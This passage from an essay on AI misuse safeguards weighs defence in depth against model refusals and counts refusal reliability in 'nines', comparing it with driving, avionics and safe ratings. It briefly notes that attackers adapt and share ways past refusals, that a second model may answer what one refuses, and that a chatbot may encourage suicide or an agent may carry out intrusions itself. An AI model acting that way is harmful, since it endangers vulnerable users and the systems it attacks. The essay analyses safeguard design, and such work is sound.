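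Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* supports part of this argument by comparing AI misuse to ordinary crimes. Breaking a window is easy, but a burglar who does it every night has to get past alarms, cameras and the police. Someone who wants to defraud an unemployment office on a large scale has to buy identities, forge payslips and avoid fraud detection. Safeguards only have to make an attack too difficult, risky or expensive for nearly everyone. OpenAI takes a similar position on responsibility, if not on refusals. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users each to secure the systems they control.

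The biology evidence fits this view quite well, because many of the questions look harmless and a second model may answer what the first refuses. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can stop a project no matter which model helped.

But the argument is much weaker when the model's reply is itself the harm. If a chatbot encourages someone to die, there is no email filter to block the message. When an agent breaks into a computer, the model carries out the attack itself, with a good deal of information about what it is doing. Outside defences against weapons exist but have gaps, and a company releasing a model now can't count on protections that someone may build in five years.

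The backward calculation can include both kinds of defence. A measure outside the model that makes disaster ten times less likely after a harmful answer relaxes the refusal target by exactly one nine. Clymer and colleagues note that such measures would lower the chance of success or the damage per success in their model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a refusal rate alone does not make a model safe, but the rate can still matter. How much it matters depends on how good the other defences are, and for suicidal users it matters a great deal.

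### Does AI need unprecedented reliability?

People who worry most about AI sometimes say it will need more nines of reliability than any earlier technology, because so many people use it and its worst failure could be so large. Sceptics of the whole effort add that even 99% reliability is hard to reach with a neural network, and that reliability tends to drop when conditions change.

Driving is a counterexample to the second claim. Human drivers crash roughly once in 100,000 miles and meet several hazards in each mile, so their reliability is around six nines per hazard. Self-driving cars have reached similar reliability, but only after many years of work on that one task, and a crash kills a few people at most.

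Refusing harmful requests also requires fewer nines than some other safety-critical tasks. The weapons example needed 5.2 nines, and a more cautious reader might insist on seven, but a flight controller needs 14.6 nines per input by Butler and Finelli's standard. A developer also needs the highest refusal reliability only for the small share of requests where a failure could kill many people. Two or three nines may be enough for most others.

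The question is harder because attackers adapt. They study a model's defenses and tell each other what works. Engineers developed failure rates for wear and accidents, and those rates don't describe this situation, however many nines they have. Safe makers faced the same problem long ago, and they don't quote a failure rate. The American rating TL-30, for example, means that a safe withstood skilled testers with ordinary tools for 30 minutes of working time.
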